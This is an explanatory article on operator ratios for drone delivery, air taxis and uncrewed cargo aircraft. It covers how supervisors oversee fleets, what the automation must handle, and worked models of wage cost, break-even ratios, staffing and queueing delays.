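# Operator ratios and the economics of drone delivery and air taxis

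## What an operator ratio is and who does the supervising

The operator ratio is the number of uncrewed aircraft in flight for each person who supervises them from the ground. It is usually written 1:N, so 1:20 means one person and twenty aircraft. Cost forecasts in three young businesses depend on this ratio: parcel delivery by small drone, passenger air taxis, and regional cargo flights with no pilot on board. Companies in all three hope eventually to run many aircraft with few people. A supervisor's hourly wage is the same whether two drones or twenty are in the air, so the wage cost per drone at 1:20 is a tenth of what it is at 1:2. This calculation does not establish whether one person can keep twenty aircraft safe.

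Under US rules, the person at the desk is called the "remote pilot in command". Companies and researchers also use "flight coordinator", "vehicle supervisor" and "operator". "Supervisor" describes the work best because the person seldom steers anything. It is also clearer than "operator", which in aviation usually means the company that runs the aircraft.

### From two pilots per aircraft to many aircraft per pilot

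On an airliner, two pilots fly one aircraft, a ratio of 2:1. Both pilots are on board and attend only to that aircraft. Saephan and Sadler's NASA paper *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* uses this traditional flight deck as its point of comparison.

A small drone on an ordinary commercial job, such as a roof survey, flies at 1:1, meaning one pilot to one drone. The pilot stands outdoors with a controller and keeps the drone in sight, often with help from a visual observer, who watches the drone and the sky around it and warns of approaching aircraft. This ratio is the default under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) small-drone regulations, and a company that wants a higher one needs a waiver. One such waiver lifts section 107.35 of the regulations, so that one person may act as pilot, or as visual observer, for several small drones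 at once. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, a project of the FAA-funded university group ASSURE, lists package delivery first among the uses that would gain from a looser rule. Delivery would gain because a 1:1 flight with an observer takes two paid people, as many as an airliner's cockpit, to move a parcel that may weigh a kilogram.

A delivery drone also has to fly to customers some kilometres away, where the person responsible for it cannot see it. This is called flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Because that person relies on a screen, they have no physical reason to stand near the drone or to supervise only one.

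In 2019, the delivery company Flytrex had one person supervising each drone, Mims (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, expected a single person to handle a dozen eventually, but thought that for at least another decade a human would have to stay attentive throughout every flight. Seven years later, a Flytrex supervisor in the Dallas area, Trevor Wischnewsky, supervises up to ten drones at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. The wage bill depends on the average over a paid shift, which is lower.

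Regulators cap the ratio, and the caps differ widely even for one company. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), a set of slides from the delivery company Wing, lists 1:32 and 1:100 under two US rules and 1:50 in Australia. The 1:32 permission also limits each supervisor to six "nests", the sites from which Wing's drones fly.

### One supervisor or a team

Strictly, 1:N describes one supervisor who is solely responsible for N aircraft. In an m:N operation, a team of m supervisors shares responsibility for N aircraft, and each member switches between aircraft and tasks as needed. Suppose three supervisors share sixty drones, an average of 1:20. If one drone develops a problem and needs a supervisor's full attention, the other two must supervise the remaining fifty-nine, nearly thirty each. A team can therefore give an aircraft in trouble one person's full attention without neglecting the rest,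 which a lone supervisor cannot do, but only if the other members have enough spare capacity to take on that person's remaining aircraft.

Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, treats this kind of switch, from shared supervision to a dedicated pilot for one aircraft and back, as one of three components of a strategy for bringing such fleets into shared airspace. The paper collects ideas from a NASA-convened working group of government and industry experts and disclaims any consensus among them. The group, formerly called the m:N Working Group, has since dropped the ratio from its name. Commercial UAV News reports that its researchers now give weight to air traffic density, the size of the area and the exact role of the human as well as the number of aircraft. Without those details, a ratio gives little indication of how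 hard the job is.

### A supervisor's shift

Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, supervises its US flights from offices in Palo Alto and the Dallas-Fort Worth area. Blanks compares the work to air traffic control in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. A supervisor on duty may be handling flights in Virginia or Texas. Supervisors have no joystick, and nobody receives live video from the drones.

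The first supervisor of the day runs a series of checks on the drones so that they are ready when shops begin sending orders. After that, according to DroneDJ, the supervisor mostly watches and verifies until their last drone lands and the next supervisor, possibly in a different state, takes over.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the supervisor's workstation in more detail. In this study by Oregon State University and Wing, supervisors worked hour-long sessions with Wing's interface while a simulator generated the deliveries. The left-hand monitor showed the drones in flight, with a text weather report for Dallas-Fort Worth airport in one corner. Most of the right-hand monitor was a map of crewed aircraft, drawn from the position signals they broadcast (a system called ADS-B), with a message channel down the side. Eye trackers showed that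 the supervisors looked most at the map of crewed aircraft and second most at Wing's interface.

The researchers based the events in each session on an ordinary shift. A crewed aircraft approached the delivery area, later two did so at overlapping times, and near the end a new weather report showed high winds or low cloud. The supervisor had to notice each aircraft, follow its position relative to the drones and judge whether to act. The right response to the weather report was to pause operations. That is a single decision for the whole fleet, so it should take about as long with ninety drones in the air as with nine.

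Some decisions do concern a single aircraft. Wischnewsky recalled intervening to bring a drone back safely after it had taken off seconds before the wind suddenly picked up. At Zipline, another delivery company, supervisors can override a drone's flight path if bad weather closes in or another aircraft enters the airspace unexpectedly, according to the company's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones*. Flytrex requires its supervisors to have an FAA drone pilot's certificate and complete a training course of several weeks, so that they can take over a drone if they must. Bash justified keeping a person in the job by citing "a really long tail of really weird situations", ranging from air traffic emergencies to volcanic eruptions.

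### What the software has to do first

Raju gives the cruising speed of Wing's drone as 104 kilometres an hour, or about 29 metres a second. While a supervisor spends twenty seconds on one drone, every other drone in the fleet travels almost 600 metres unwatched. One person can therefore cover several aircraft only if software handles every task that cannot wait that long.

Navigation is the clearest case. A person who steers by hand can steer only one aircraft. At Wing, software plans each route and the drone follows it, so an individual flight needs no human input.

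Separation from other traffic is harder because it depends on knowing where the other aircraft are. Wing's drones receive ADS-B signals from crewed aircraft, and regulators have approved its automated system for detecting and avoiding them, which lets the company operate without visual observers in its main operations. ADS-B reveals only aircraft that carry a working transmitter. To keep their drones apart, Wing and its competitors share their planned flight paths over a network, and software adjusts any that conflict. In Dallas, where Raju counts six active or planned delivery companies, supervisors would otherwise have to settle those conflicts among themselves.

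Handling faults is the third task. A drone with a failing motor and a limited battery cannot wait in the air until its supervisor is free, so the onboard software must detect the fault and either bring the drone home or land it somewhere safe. Wing fits its drones with more than one battery, motor and navigation system. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* says that this redundancy keeps the aircraft flying even if a component fails, and that onboard software checks the aircraft's health throughout the flight.

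Most of this account comes from Wing, which has a stake in it. Adams and colleagues agree that highly automated systems of this kind can respond to unexpected events without human intervention, but they did the research in partnership with Wing. A company's list of automated functions also doesn't show how often a person has to handle a problem that the automation can't. Saephan and Sadler report that NASA's working group has suggested that a supervisor's workload depends on the number of these exceptions rather than the number of aircraft itself.

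Supervisors of larger aircraft also have to talk to air traffic controllers. Small delivery drones mostly avoid this by flying low and coordinating through software. An air taxi crossing controlled airspace would, at least at first, need clearances by voice radio like any other aircraft, which Lacher identifies as a potential barrier to routine m:N operations. In Saephan and Sadler's simulated air taxi route from San Jose to the San Francisco ferry terminal, each northbound flight needed seven radio calls. Those calls would take about 100 seconds per flight, based on the average durations they measured for pilots handling four aircraft. A supervisor cannot make two calls at once, so each additional flight adds about 100 seconds to that person's total radio time.

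### Flight supervision and ground labour

Supervising flights is only part of the human work in a delivery network. People also pack and load orders, charge or change batteries, inspect and repair aircraft, and fix problems on the pad. Wing has separate staff in each service area, called Ground Support Operators, for hands-on tasks such as repositioning a drone on its charging pad. Flight supervisors normally also talk to staff at the nests, a duty that Adams and colleagues removed from their simulated sessions.

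The need for flight supervision grows with the number of aircraft in the air at once, while ground labour grows with the number of parcels, flights and sites. A company that goes from 1:10 to 1:20 halves the supervisor time per flight hour, but it still has to load the same number of parcels and charge the same number of batteries. Automatic loading or charging can make ground work cheaper too, but a higher operator ratio does not.

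Centralising the supervisors does not remove ground labour, because someone at each launch site must still hand over the goods. Ross Pontes, a flight operations manager at Zipline, said the company has a control centre in North Carolina partly to avoid the cost of posting supervisors in small buildings at hundreds or thousands of launch sites.

Visual observers work outdoors, but their wages belong under flight supervision because their job is to keep flights safe. The operator ratio leaves them out, so a company that reports 1:10 and also pays observers along the route has higher labour costs than the ratio suggests.

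### Three businesses at three stages

Small-drone delivery is the only one of the three businesses in which remote supervision of many aircraft is routine. Saephan and Sadler note that by November 2024, five US companies held the air carrier certification to deliver packages beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in limited areas. By May 2026, Wing had made more than 800,000 commercial deliveries across three continents with a drone that weighs 5.3 kilograms and carries about one kilogram. Zipline is seeking FAA approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*).

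Air taxis are electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs) and carry a few passengers on short trips. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that nobody in the United States bought a ticket for one in 2026, and that no model has FAA type certification, the design approval required for routine commercial service. The leading US developers, Joby and Archer, are starting with a pilot on board, and both now aim for their first US passenger operations in 2027, according to *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026).

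For now, air taxis are making only demonstration flights. In October, Beta Technologies received the first FAA "market survey" authorisation for an aircraft of this type (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Clears BETA's ALIA eVTOL for Demonstration Flights*), and in November Archer received permission for piloted flights from conventional runways. Archer's chief executive said he planned to be his aircraft's first passenger himself, in 2027, although two weeks later Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) described both companies as already carrying passengers. Operator ratios for air taxis therefore exist only in business plans so far.

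Regional cargo aircraft are further along in automation, though still in testing. Joby's converted Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aeroplane, flew 3,199 miles across the United States in stages, with supervisors on the ground up to 2,323 miles away. AIN reports that Joby acquired the aircraft when it bought Xwing. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), the aircraft taxied, took off, cruised and landed on its own. A safety pilot was on board throughout and, by the company's account, never touched the controls. Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, describes similar work by Reliable Robotics with its own Caravan, including automatic taxi, take-off and landing. The remote pilot was in California, and a safety pilot was on board.

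Elroy Air went further in late August by flying its Chaparral cargo aircraft with nobody on board, Popa (2026) reports in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana*. The Chaparral, a hybrid-electric aircraft that takes off vertically, flew from a Louisiana airport with controlled airspace. These were the first uncrewed flights in the FAA programme that lets companies fly real missions before certification. The two Caravans each needed at least two people, a safety pilot in the cockpit and a supervisor on the ground, which is the same ratio as an airliner.

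## How supervision enters the cost of a flight hour

A flight hour has six costs: energy, maintenance, batteries, ownership, ground labour and supervision. Ownership is the purchase price spread over the aircraft's working life. Batteries are counted separately because they wear out after several hundred charges. *A Sequential Framework for Urban Drone Delivery* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models a network for Seoul in which replacement batteries cost about ten times as much as the electricity to charge them. Only the supervision cost depends directly on the operator ratio.

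Apart from labour, a small delivery drone costs little to fly. Figliozzi (2018), in *Modeling the Sustainability of Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Technologies*, put the drone at $5.57 per flight hour, its batteries at $4.06 and its electricity at $0.15, or $9.78 in all. Those prices are eight years old, but few people qualified to supervise aircraft in the United States would work for close to $9.78 an hour. A company that gives each drone its own supervisor therefore spends most of its money on wages.

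### Dividing the wage by the ratio

Let W be the supervisor's loaded wage, meaning the full hourly cost of employing that person, including benefits and payroll taxes. Let N be the number of aircraft in flight per supervisor. One paid hour of supervision then covers N flight hours, so:

supervision cost per flight hour = W / N

With W at $60, supervision costs $60 per flight hour at 1:1, $12 at 1:5, $3 at 1:20, $1.20 at 1:50 and $0.60 at 1:100. To match a company's actual wage bill, N has to be the effective ratio, aircraft flight hours divided by paid supervisor hours, because the company also pays for idle time and relief staff.

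Each extra aircraft saves less than the one before. Going from N aircraft to N + 1 saves W/N − W/(N + 1), or W/(N(N + 1)). The second aircraft saves $30 per flight hour and the third saves $10. The twenty-first saves 14 cents, and the fifty-first about 2 cents.

Supervision costs $60 per flight hour at 1:1, so that is the most any higher ratio can save. A ratio of 1:N saves 1 − 1/N of that cost, which is 80% at 1:5, 95% at 1:20 and 99% at 1:100. Moving from 1:20 to 1:100 gives each person five times as many aircraft to supervise and saves another $2.40 per flight hour.

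That saving looks much larger as a share of supervision costs than as a share of total costs. With 1,000 drones in the air, moving from 1:20 to 1:100 cuts the number of supervisors on duty from 50 to 10, so the company can truthfully report an 80% cut in supervision costs. But if all other costs come to $12 per flight hour, the total falls from $15 to $12.60, a cut of 16%.

### From flight hours to deliveries

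Customers pay per delivery rather than per flight hour. If each delivery takes t flight hours, supervision costs W × t / N per delivery. When a delivery takes a quarter of an hour, supervision at the $60 hourly wage costs $15 at 1:1, $3 at 1:5 and $0.75 at 1:20.

A quarter of an hour of flight per delivery is a reasonable figure for a large city. The monthly distances and cruising speeds that Nam and colleagues calculate for Seoul give 0.22 flight hours per delivery for a network with one hub and 0.30 for a network with three, the lowest and highest values. Extra hubs shorten the longest trip, but parcels that cross from one hub's zone to another's have to change drones, which increases total flying time. Suburban deliveries can be much quicker. Wing's drone cruises at 104 kilometres an hour, so the round trip to a customer six kilometres away takes about seven minutes, plus the time to climb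 and to lower the parcel.

Halving the average delivery time, t, reduces the supervision cost per parcel by the same amount as doubling the number of aircraft per operator, N. A company at 1:20 that cuts its average delivery time from 15 minutes to 7.5 pays the same for supervision per parcel as one that keeps 15-minute deliveries and moves to 1:40.

### The break-even ratio

Let P be the price of a delivery and c all its costs apart from supervision, including ground labour. The company breaks even when P = c + W × t / N. Solving for N gives the break-even ratio:

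N* = W × t / (P − c)

With W = $60, t = 0.25 hours, P = $4 and c = $3, supervision costs $15 per delivery at 1:1 and the company has $1 left to pay for it. N* is therefore 15. The table shows this example at ratios from 1:1 to 1:100.

| Ratio | Supervision per flight hour | Supervision per delivery | Total cost per delivery | Profit or loss at a $4 price | Share of possible saving made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
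| 1:1 | $60.00 | $15.00 | $18.00 | −$14.00 | 0% |
| 1:5 | $12.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 | −$2.00 | 80% |
| 1:15 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $0.00 | 93% |
| 1:20 | $3.00 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.25 | 95% |
| 1:50 | $1.20 | $0.30 | $3.30 | $0.70 | 98% |
| 1:100 | $0.60 | $0.15 | $3.15 | $0.85 | 99% |

Despite diminishing returns in cost, the last few per cent of the saving are important to the company. At 1:15 it has made 93% of the possible saving and earns nothing, so all of its profit comes from the remaining 7%. Profit per delivery is (P − c) × (1 − N*/N), so at twice the break-even ratio the company earns half of the $1 it would earn if supervision were free. Going from 1:20 to 1:100 more than triples profit per delivery, from 25 cents to 85 cents, although total cost falls by only 16%.

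The break-even ratio is very sensitive to c. If other costs rise from $3 to $3.50, N* doubles to 30. At $3.90 it is 150. At $4 or more, the company can't break even at any ratio, because other costs alone equal or exceed revenue.

The formula also treats c as independent of N, which favors high ratios. Figliozzi notes that flying beyond the pilot's sight takes more sophisticated software, sensors and communications. In the example, going from 1:20 to 1:100 saves 60 cents per delivery. If the automation needed for that step adds more than 60 cents to c, each delivery costs more at the higher ratio.

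### How published models count labour

Published models rarely express labour cost as W/N. They use various other units, and the choice of unit can make a higher ratio appear several times more or less valuable.

Figliozzi calculates labour cost per flight hour in two scenarios. In the pessimistic one, regulation requires a pilot for every drone in the air, and support staff bring the average down to 0.9 drones per staff member. In the optimistic one, each staff member covers ten drones. Staff cost per flight hour falls from $57.87 to $5.21 between the two, which fits W/N, where W is an hourly cost of about $52 per staff member and N is the number of drones each one covers. Other costs stay at $9.78, so the total falls from $67.64 to $14.98.

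However, Figliozzi's staff include technicians and customer service workers, whose work doesn't shrink when a pilot supervises more drones. At 0.9 drones per staff member, each drone has one pilot and about 0.11 of a support worker. That support costs $5.79 per flight hour, more than all staff cost in the optimistic scenario. If each pilot supervises 10 drones but support per drone stays the same, the total is about $20.80 rather than $14.98. The remaining saving of about $5.80 comes from using less support per drone.

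A second convention also charges labour for aircraft time on the ground. Airlines do this when they report costs per block hour, which runs from the departure gate to the arrival gate and so includes taxiing. FAA's *Aircraft Operating Costs*, the agency's reference for cost-benefit studies, uses block hours for airlines. Taxiing is a small part of most airline trips, but a delivery drone may spend as long on its pad as in the air. Suppose a drone flies for fifteen minutes per delivery and then loads and charges for another fifteen. Moving from 1:5 to 1:20 saves $4.50 per delivery if W/N is charged for the full half hour, but $2.25 if it is charged for flight time alone. The larger figure is right only if parked drones count towards the supervisor's limit. In that case, a supervisor with twenty drones has an average of ten in flight, so the operator ratio is really 1:10.

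Nam and colleagues calculate labour per hub. They allow four person-minutes per flight for loading, battery changes and checks, and round the hourly requirement up to whole people. They then add one person per hub for management and support, and pay everyone for an 18-hour day. The model has no separate term for flight supervision, so assigning more drones to each supervisor doesn't lower its costs. The single-hub network has about 19 drones in the air on average, which one supervisor could cover at a ratio of 1:20. At $60 an hour, that supervisor would add 68 cents to the model's figure of $1.18 per delivery. At the model's labour rate, which is Korea's minimum wage plus an allowance for paid rest, the supervisor would add 10 cents. A ratio of 1:100 would save this hub nothing further, because it would still need one supervisor for the whole shift.

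Other models divide a year's salary by the hours the aircraft flies that year. The FAA does this for charter and corporate aircraft after adding benefits, typically 30% of wages. This method makes labour look very expensive on aircraft that seldom fly. The FAA's *Labor Cost Factors* gives a crew cost of $312 per flight hour for small single-engine turboprops with a paid pilot. These aircraft fly about 333 hours a year, so the pilot costs roughly $104,000 a year, or $50 for each hour of a 2,080-hour working year.

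Replacing that pilot with a $60-an-hour supervisor at 1:20 cuts the cost per flight hour from $312 to $3. Of the $309 saved, the ratio accounts for only $57. The other $252 would be saved even at 1:1, provided the supervisor always had an aircraft in the air, because the company would no longer be paying for six hours of a pilot's time to get one hour of flying. For the same class of turboprop, *Aircraft Operating Costs* puts the crew cost at only $80 an hour, on the grounds that owners often fly these aircraft themselves. In a model built on that figure, the total saving would be just $77.

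The last convention is labour's share of total cost. McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery* puts labour at up to 95% of the direct operating cost of a single-package delivery. This share depends on the size of the other costs as well as on labour. Janning, Armanini and Fasel (2024), in *Future Pathways for eVTOLs*, compare four air taxi designs with targets published by Uber. The pilot accounts for 36% of direct operating cost in Uber's figures and 10% to 19% in theirs. Their aircraft fly fewer hours a year, which should raise the hourly cost of a salaried pilot, but the pilot's share is still lower because ownership accounts for 27% to 43% of their costs, compared with 8% of Uber's. Replacing pilots with supervisors on the same pay at a ratio of 1:20 would cut direct operating cost by 34% on Uber's figures and by less than 10% in their case with the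 lowest pilot share.

A cost's share of the total also falls more slowly than the cost itself. Between Figliozzi's two scenarios, staff cost per flight hour drops by 91%, while its share of the total falls from 85.6% to 34.8%. The share depends on which costs the modeller includes in the total. Crew make up about 24% of what US passenger airlines spend on operating their aircraft. At the largest of these airlines, aircraft operation is half of all spending, so crew make up closer to 12% of the total.

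### Whether $60 an hour is realistic

The cost of supervision depends first on what the wage includes. *Labor Cost Factors* distinguishes the direct wage, the wage plus benefits, and a "fully loaded" cost that also includes a portion of company overheads. W is the wage plus benefits. Overheads in aircraft manufacturing have historically added 50% to 100% to that figure, which would raise $60 to between $90 and $120. Using the fully loaded cost makes sense only if spending on rent, equipment and management falls along with the number of supervisors.

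With benefits at 30%, a W of $60 corresponds to a salary of about $96,000. The average US wage was $69,770 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Nobody publishes an official wage for drone delivery supervisors, so the test uses similar jobs. The BLS gives a median of $122,670 in May 2024 for commercial pilots, a category that excludes airline pilots. Its *National Aviation Day 2025* (2025) gives averages of $142,960 for the same pilots and $142,740 for air traffic controllers. The FAA supplies the 2023 salary for airfield operations specialists, who coordinate ground activity at airports, and hourly pay for drone pilots by aircraft weight. The table adds 30% to each for benefits, applies the result to the $4 delivery, and rounds the break-even ratio up to a whole aircraft.

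| Comparison job | Hourly wage | W with 30% benefits | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield operations specialist, average | $30 | $39 | 1:10 |
| Drone pilot, aircraft under 5 lb | $47 | $61 | 1:16 |
| Commercial pilot, median | $59 | $77 | 1:20 |
| Air traffic controller, average | $69 | $89 | 1:23 |
| Commercial pilot, average | $69 | $89 | 1:23 |
| Drone pilot, aircraft of 5 to 55 lb | $94 | $122 | 1:31 |

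Compared with these jobs, $60 is plausible but towards the low end. Wing's 5.3-kilogram drone falls in the FAA's 5-to-55-pound class, where pay is highest, at $94. But that figure is probably a poor guide to a delivery company's payroll, because it comes from a market research survey of drones in general. Pilots of aircraft over 55 pounds earn less, at $75, so the type of job seems to matter more than the size of the aircraft. The survey also puts battery charging for the 5-to-55-pound class at $3 a year. At Figliozzi's electricity cost, that covers about twenty flight hours, which a delivery drone would fly in days.

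The case for using controllers' pay is that the two jobs make similar demands. In AIN's *drone industry faces talent crunch* (2026), McDanolds, who managed a team at the delivery company Flirtey that could fly up to ten drones at once, said the team "had to think like air traffic controllers". He also said no formal training path for the role exists yet, which makes its pay hard to predict. Regulation could lower wages. According to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*, the FAA's proposed rule for routine BVLOS flights would not require supervisors to hold an FAA pilot's certificate. Companies could then recruit from a much larger pool, perhaps at wages closer to an airfield specialist's than a pilot's.

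An error in W matters less as the ratio rises, because N divides the error too. If the true figure is $120 rather than $60, supervision costs an extra $15 per delivery at 1:1, 75 cents at 1:20 and 15 cents at 1:100. For the company selling $4 deliveries, the extra 75 cents at 1:20 turns a profit of 25 cents into a loss of 50 cents. The company would need a ratio of 1:30 to break even.

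## From the permitted ratio to the staffing bill

At 1:20, a supervisor on $60 an hour costs $3 per flight hour only if twenty aircraft are flying during every hour on the payroll. A permitted ratio of 1:20 doesn't guarantee that. It is the most aircraft that one supervisor may have in flight at once, so it describes the busiest minute of a shift, and the company also pays for the quiet minutes and the breaks. The effective ratio, flight hours divided by paid supervisor hours, includes all of that time:

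effective ratio = permitted ratio × average share of the limit in use / paid hours per desk hour

If the limit is 20 aircraft per operator, fleets average half the limit, and each hour at the desk requires 1.25 paid hours to cover breaks, handovers and standby, the effective ratio is 20 × 0.5 / 1.25, or 8. Supervision then costs $7.50 per flight hour, two and a half times the $3 it would cost at the permitted ratio.

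That difference makes the $4 delivery described earlier unprofitable, since it has $3 of other costs and breaks even at 1:15. At an effective ratio of 1:8, supervision costs $1.88 per delivery, and the company loses 88 cents on each one instead of earning 25 cents. To reach an effective ratio of 1:15 on the same terms, it would need a permitted ratio of 1:38.

### Quiet hours and breaks

An ordinary day of food deliveries could easily produce the assumed average of half the limit. Suppose a supervisor's desk is open for twelve hours, with twenty drones in the air for four hours around lunch and dinner and five for the other eight. The drones fly 120 hours in total, an average of ten in the air at a time. Including cover for breaks, the company pays for 15 supervisor hours, which again gives 8 flight hours per paid supervisor hour.

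A network ten times as large can do better because it can send supervisors home between peaks. It needs ten at the peaks but only three in the quiet hours, which comes to 64 desk hours, or 80 paid hours, for 1,200 flight hours. Its effective ratio is 15, with the same permitted limit of 20. But this requires seven of the ten to work lunch and dinner and go unpaid in between. If the company has to offer them continuous eight-hour shifts, it loses much of the gain.

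Remote driving of lorries has the same problem. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that demand for remote drivers varied over the working day, and that the best staffing ratio depended on fleet size, operating hours and how long a lorry could acceptably wait. It suggests future research on coordinating control centres in different time zones. That would help a drone company to the extent that one region's lunch peak falls in another's quiet hours.

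The 1.25 has a precedent in air traffic control. Britain has regulated controllers' hours since 1992, according to the CAA, its aviation regulator. On a pilots' forum, PPRuNe Radar (2008), in *ATC VOLUNTARY OVERTIME BAN*, quoted the British rule that controllers could work no more than two hours without a break of at least 30 minutes. With the minimum break, two hours at the desk takes 2.5 paid hours, a ratio of 1.25. Where traffic was light, controllers could work for up to four hours, with a proportionally longer break.

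Under such a rule, breaks alone use up the whole 1.25 and leave nothing for handovers or standby. The controllers' international federation goes further, holding that duty and breaks together should average no more than 32 hours a week (IFATCA, 2024). If a company paid supervisors for 40 hours a week but followed that limit and the British break rule, each would spend 25.6 hours at the desk. The company would pay for 1.56 hours per desk hour, the effective ratio would fall to 6.4, and supervision would cost $9.38 per flight hour. IFATCA represents controllers, so its limit is closer to a bargaining position than a forecast.

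Night flying adds its own constraints. In a memo to its air traffic staff, the FAA (2024) barred controllers from operational work beyond ten hours and required at least twelve hours off after a midnight shift. None of these rules applies to drone supervisors, but they show what regulators and employers have settled on for people whose job is to watch traffic on screens.

Relief also depends on handing over aircraft in flight, because otherwise a supervisor can't take a break until the last drone lands. In the FAA's *UAS Air Carrier Operations Survey* (Williams, Hu and Mofle, 2023), at least 70 of 111 respondents from across the drone industry said their organisation's policy allowed such transfers.

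### Supervisors come in whole numbers

A site with six drones aloft needs one supervisor, whether the limit is 6, 20 or 50 drones per supervisor. The supervisor's wage costs $10 per drone flight hour, or $12.50 with cover for breaks. Dividing the wage by the permitted ratio would give $1.20 at 1:50, but the site never has fifty drones aloft.

Small sites also struggle to provide relief. Four desks can share one relief person, which gives the familiar 1.25 people per desk. A single desk needs only a quarter of a relief person's time, with no other desks to share the rest. IFATCA (2025) reports that low-traffic airports in Japan commonly have only as many controllers as positions. Controllers there may get a brief break when the airspace is empty, but they can't leave long enough for lunch, so they bring their meals. A drone site with one supervisor has to stop flying during breaks or pay a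 second person. If the second person is there all day, the six drones have an effective ratio of 3, and supervision costs $20 per flight hour.

A shared control room solves both problems. Eight such sites together have 48 drones aloft, which one supervisor can cover at 1:50. This costs $1.56 per flight hour, provided the room is large enough to share relief staff too. The table shows how the benefit of a higher limit depends on how many aircraft the room covers. It assumes steady traffic, a $60 hourly wage and 1.25 paid hours per desk hour.

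| Aircraft aloft | Supervisors on duty at limits of 20 / 50 / 100 | Cost per flight hour at 1:20 | At 1:50 | At 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 / 1 / 1 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 21 | 2 / 1 / 1 | $7.14 | $3.57 | $3.57 |
| 60 | 3 / 2 / 1 | $3.75 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| 240 | 12 / 5 / 3 | $3.75 | $1.56 | $0.94 |
| 1,000 | 50 / 20 / 10 | $3.75 | $1.50 | $0.75 |

A company flying 21 aircraft needs a second supervisor for just one drone. It would do better to delay one order by a few minutes than to add that supervisor.

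Other conditions on a permission can keep an operator below the permitted ratio. Wing's permission, for example, limits each supervisor to six nests. If each nest has three drones in the air, the company's ratio is 1:18, even though it is permitted 1:32.

### Why a team answers faster than a lone supervisor

Sharing a control room also shortens the time that an aircraft waits for help. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate. Suppose each aircraft needs a supervisor's attention 0.5 times an hour, for 3 minutes on average. Twenty aircraft make ten requests an hour, which is 30 minutes of work, so a lone supervisor is busy half the time. With s for the average handling time and ρ for the share of time busy, the average wait is:

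wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here that is 3 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 3 minutes.

Now put five supervisors in one room with 100 aircraft. Each still has an average of twenty and is still busy half the time. But a request has to wait only if all five are busy at once, which happens 13% of the time, compared with 50% for the lone supervisor. When it does happen, five people are working through the queue, so it clears faster. For c supervisors, with C as the probability that all of them are busy, the formula becomes:

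wait = C × s / (c × (1 − ρ))

The average wait falls to about 9 seconds, and the share of requests that wait more than five minutes falls from 22% with a lone supervisor to 0.2% with the team.

A company can use part of this benefit to lower its wage bill. At 28 aircraft per person, the five supervisors are busy 70% of the time and a request waits 45 seconds on average. That is far less than the 3 minutes with a lone supervisor at 1:20. If a lone supervisor had 28 aircraft, requests would wait 7 minutes on average. A regulator that sets the same limit for supervisors working alone and in teams ignores this difference.

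The calculation assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that handling times vary widely around the average, and that any supervisor can switch to any aircraft without losing time. The last condition is hard to meet, because a supervisor in Texas who takes over a drone in Virginia needs to know the local airspace and weather.

A storm that affects every aircraft at once breaks the assumption of independence. If all 100 aircraft need 3 minutes of attention each at the same moment, each of the five supervisors has 20 to handle, and the last aircraft waits 57 minutes. A lone supervisor with 20 aircraft would take just as long, so pooling gains nothing. A battery-powered drone can't wait 57 minutes, so the response has to be automatic or a single command to the whole fleet. Pooling still helps in a local storm. If only 20 of the 100 aircraft need attention, the last one waits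 9 minutes.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models this kind of surge at a remote support centre for driverless cars, where requests arrive in large batches. It sets staffing by the probability that the work exceeds what the staff can handle. The batches arise because one car in difficulty sends out many simulated scenarios for people to judge, but the paper notes that the mathematics also suits disasters. It still finds remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in each car. For a drone company, average demand is therefore a poor basis for staffing. If it staffs for storms, most of the people on duty will have little to do on a clear day, and the effective ratio will be low.

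### NASA's queueing study

Saephan and Sadler applied the lone-supervisor formula to real measurements, though only of radio calls. The data came from the simulated air taxi route described earlier, on which twelve licensed pilots each managed four or twelve aircraft. The researchers timed 1,075 exchanges, from when the pilot pressed the talk button to the end. Exchanges averaged about 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 with twelve, and the researchers interpolated the averages for numbers of aircraft in between.

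They then simulated half an hour of traffic 1,000 times for each fleet size from four to twelve. Aircraft started at random points on the route, and each one generated a call when it passed a checkpoint. Each landing triggered an immediate departure request, which kept the number of aircraft constant. They used the simulated call rate in the queueing formulas to calculate busy time and average waits.

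| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of time on the radio | Average wait for a call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Busy time rises linearly with the number of aircraft, but waits rise at an increasing rate. Going from four aircraft to six adds less than 5 seconds to the average wait, while going from ten to twelve adds 27 seconds. In the two runs the paper illustrates, the longest unbroken stretch of radio work was 59 seconds with four aircraft and eleven and a half minutes with twelve.

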